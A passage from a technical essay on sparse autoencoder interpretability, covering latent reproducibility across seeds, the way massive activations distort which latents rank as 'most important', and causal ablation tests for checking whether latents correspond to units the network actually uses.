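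When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although many explanations still got good automated scores. But a stable latent isn't necessarily a unit of the network. All the SAEs minimise the same kind of loss, so they can all have the same flaw. For example, absorption lowers the L1 penalty whatever the seed, and could leave the same gap in every SAE's latent for words starting with S.

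### Faulty latents from massive activations

Researchers who can't inspect every latent often choose the ones whose removal most damages the model's predictions. In many language models, this method selects some of the least reproducible latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

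A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is the first of three coordinate axes and the activation vector is (12, 0, 0). One latent pointing along that axis could reconstruct the vector with an activation of 12. Two latents with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) could also reconstruct it with activations of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another SAE might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). The cosine between a latent from one pair and a latent from the other is only 0.36, so none of the four would count as shared.

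Removing one latent from the first pair leaves (6, −8, 0) or (6, 8, 0). The reconstruction then has a large value in the second coordinate that was not in the original activation. This may make the model's predictions much worse, so the latent looks important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. This caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

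In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. An L1 penalty discourages the cancelling pair because, in the example, the penalty is 20 for the pair and 12 for the single latent. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their preferred remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which raised the share of matched latents in affected models to between 73% and 99.5%.

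Only about 1% of active latents had this fault, and Gemma 2 was largely unaffected. After the correction, 44% to 68% of all latents recurred, so massive activations explain the failures at the top of the ranking but not seed dependence in general.

Anyone who visualises the "most important" latents of an affected SAE may therefore be visualising these faulty ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire almost exclusively on the start-of-text token. The model processes text from left to right, so later tokens cannot change the activation there. A prompt search that scores each prompt by its highest activation at any position could return arbitrary text with a very high score.

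### From what drives a latent to what it does

An optimised input shows what activates a latent, but not how the latent affects the rest of the network. A latent that activates only on "small" is monosemantic, but if no later layer uses its direction, removing it won't change the model's predictions, and it isn't a unit the network uses. The optimised prompts would look the same whether or not later layers used the direction.

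The simplest causal test is to subtract the latent's contribution, $f_i d_i$, from the original activation vector and measure the change in the output. The result needs a baseline, such as the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same size, because any large enough change to the activations will affect the output.

A more specific test would use two ordinary sentences, such as "She opened the old hive" and "She opened the old box", because a latent's effect on an optimised prompt may not carry over to normal text. Researchers could run the model on the "box" sentence and add the extra contribution the latent makes in the "hive" sentence. If the predictions move towards those for "hive", the latent can produce part of the difference between the sentences. Subtracting the same amount in the "hive" sentence should move the predictions the other way. Repeating the test on SAEs with frozen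 parts would show whether learned directions do better.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combined a causal test with retraining. Li removed a latent from the vision model DINOv2 or SigLIP, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

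with both sums taken over the same images. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

Two latents with similar decoder directions can still fail the test, because they can add almost the same vector on different parts of an image. If their activations are equally strong overall, the error at the edited layer is $2 - 2c\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions and $\rho$ is the cosine of the activations across image positions. With $c = 0.97$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the error is 0.84, far above the limit. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, so more data might raise the pass rates. Even a pair that passes could be part of a larger group that the network uses together.

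None of the main studies of these controls used feature visualisation. Heap and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, judged latents from ordinary text. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with untrained ones, but used ImageNet photographs at four levels of activation instead of optimised images. Some trained latents looked clearer in layers 3 and 9, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Thompson and colleagues ran prompt searches on random directions, which is closer to feature visualisation, but they used no SAE and measured activation and fluency, not whether people could find a theme.

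A direct test could run the same prompt search on latents from a trained network, a random network and an SAE with a frozen encoder, matched for how often they fire. Readers would describe the theme of each set of prompts without knowing its source, and the researchers would check how well each description predicts the latent's activations on new text. If the descriptions predicted activations equally well for all three sources, clear prompts would not be evidence that the network had learned the feature.
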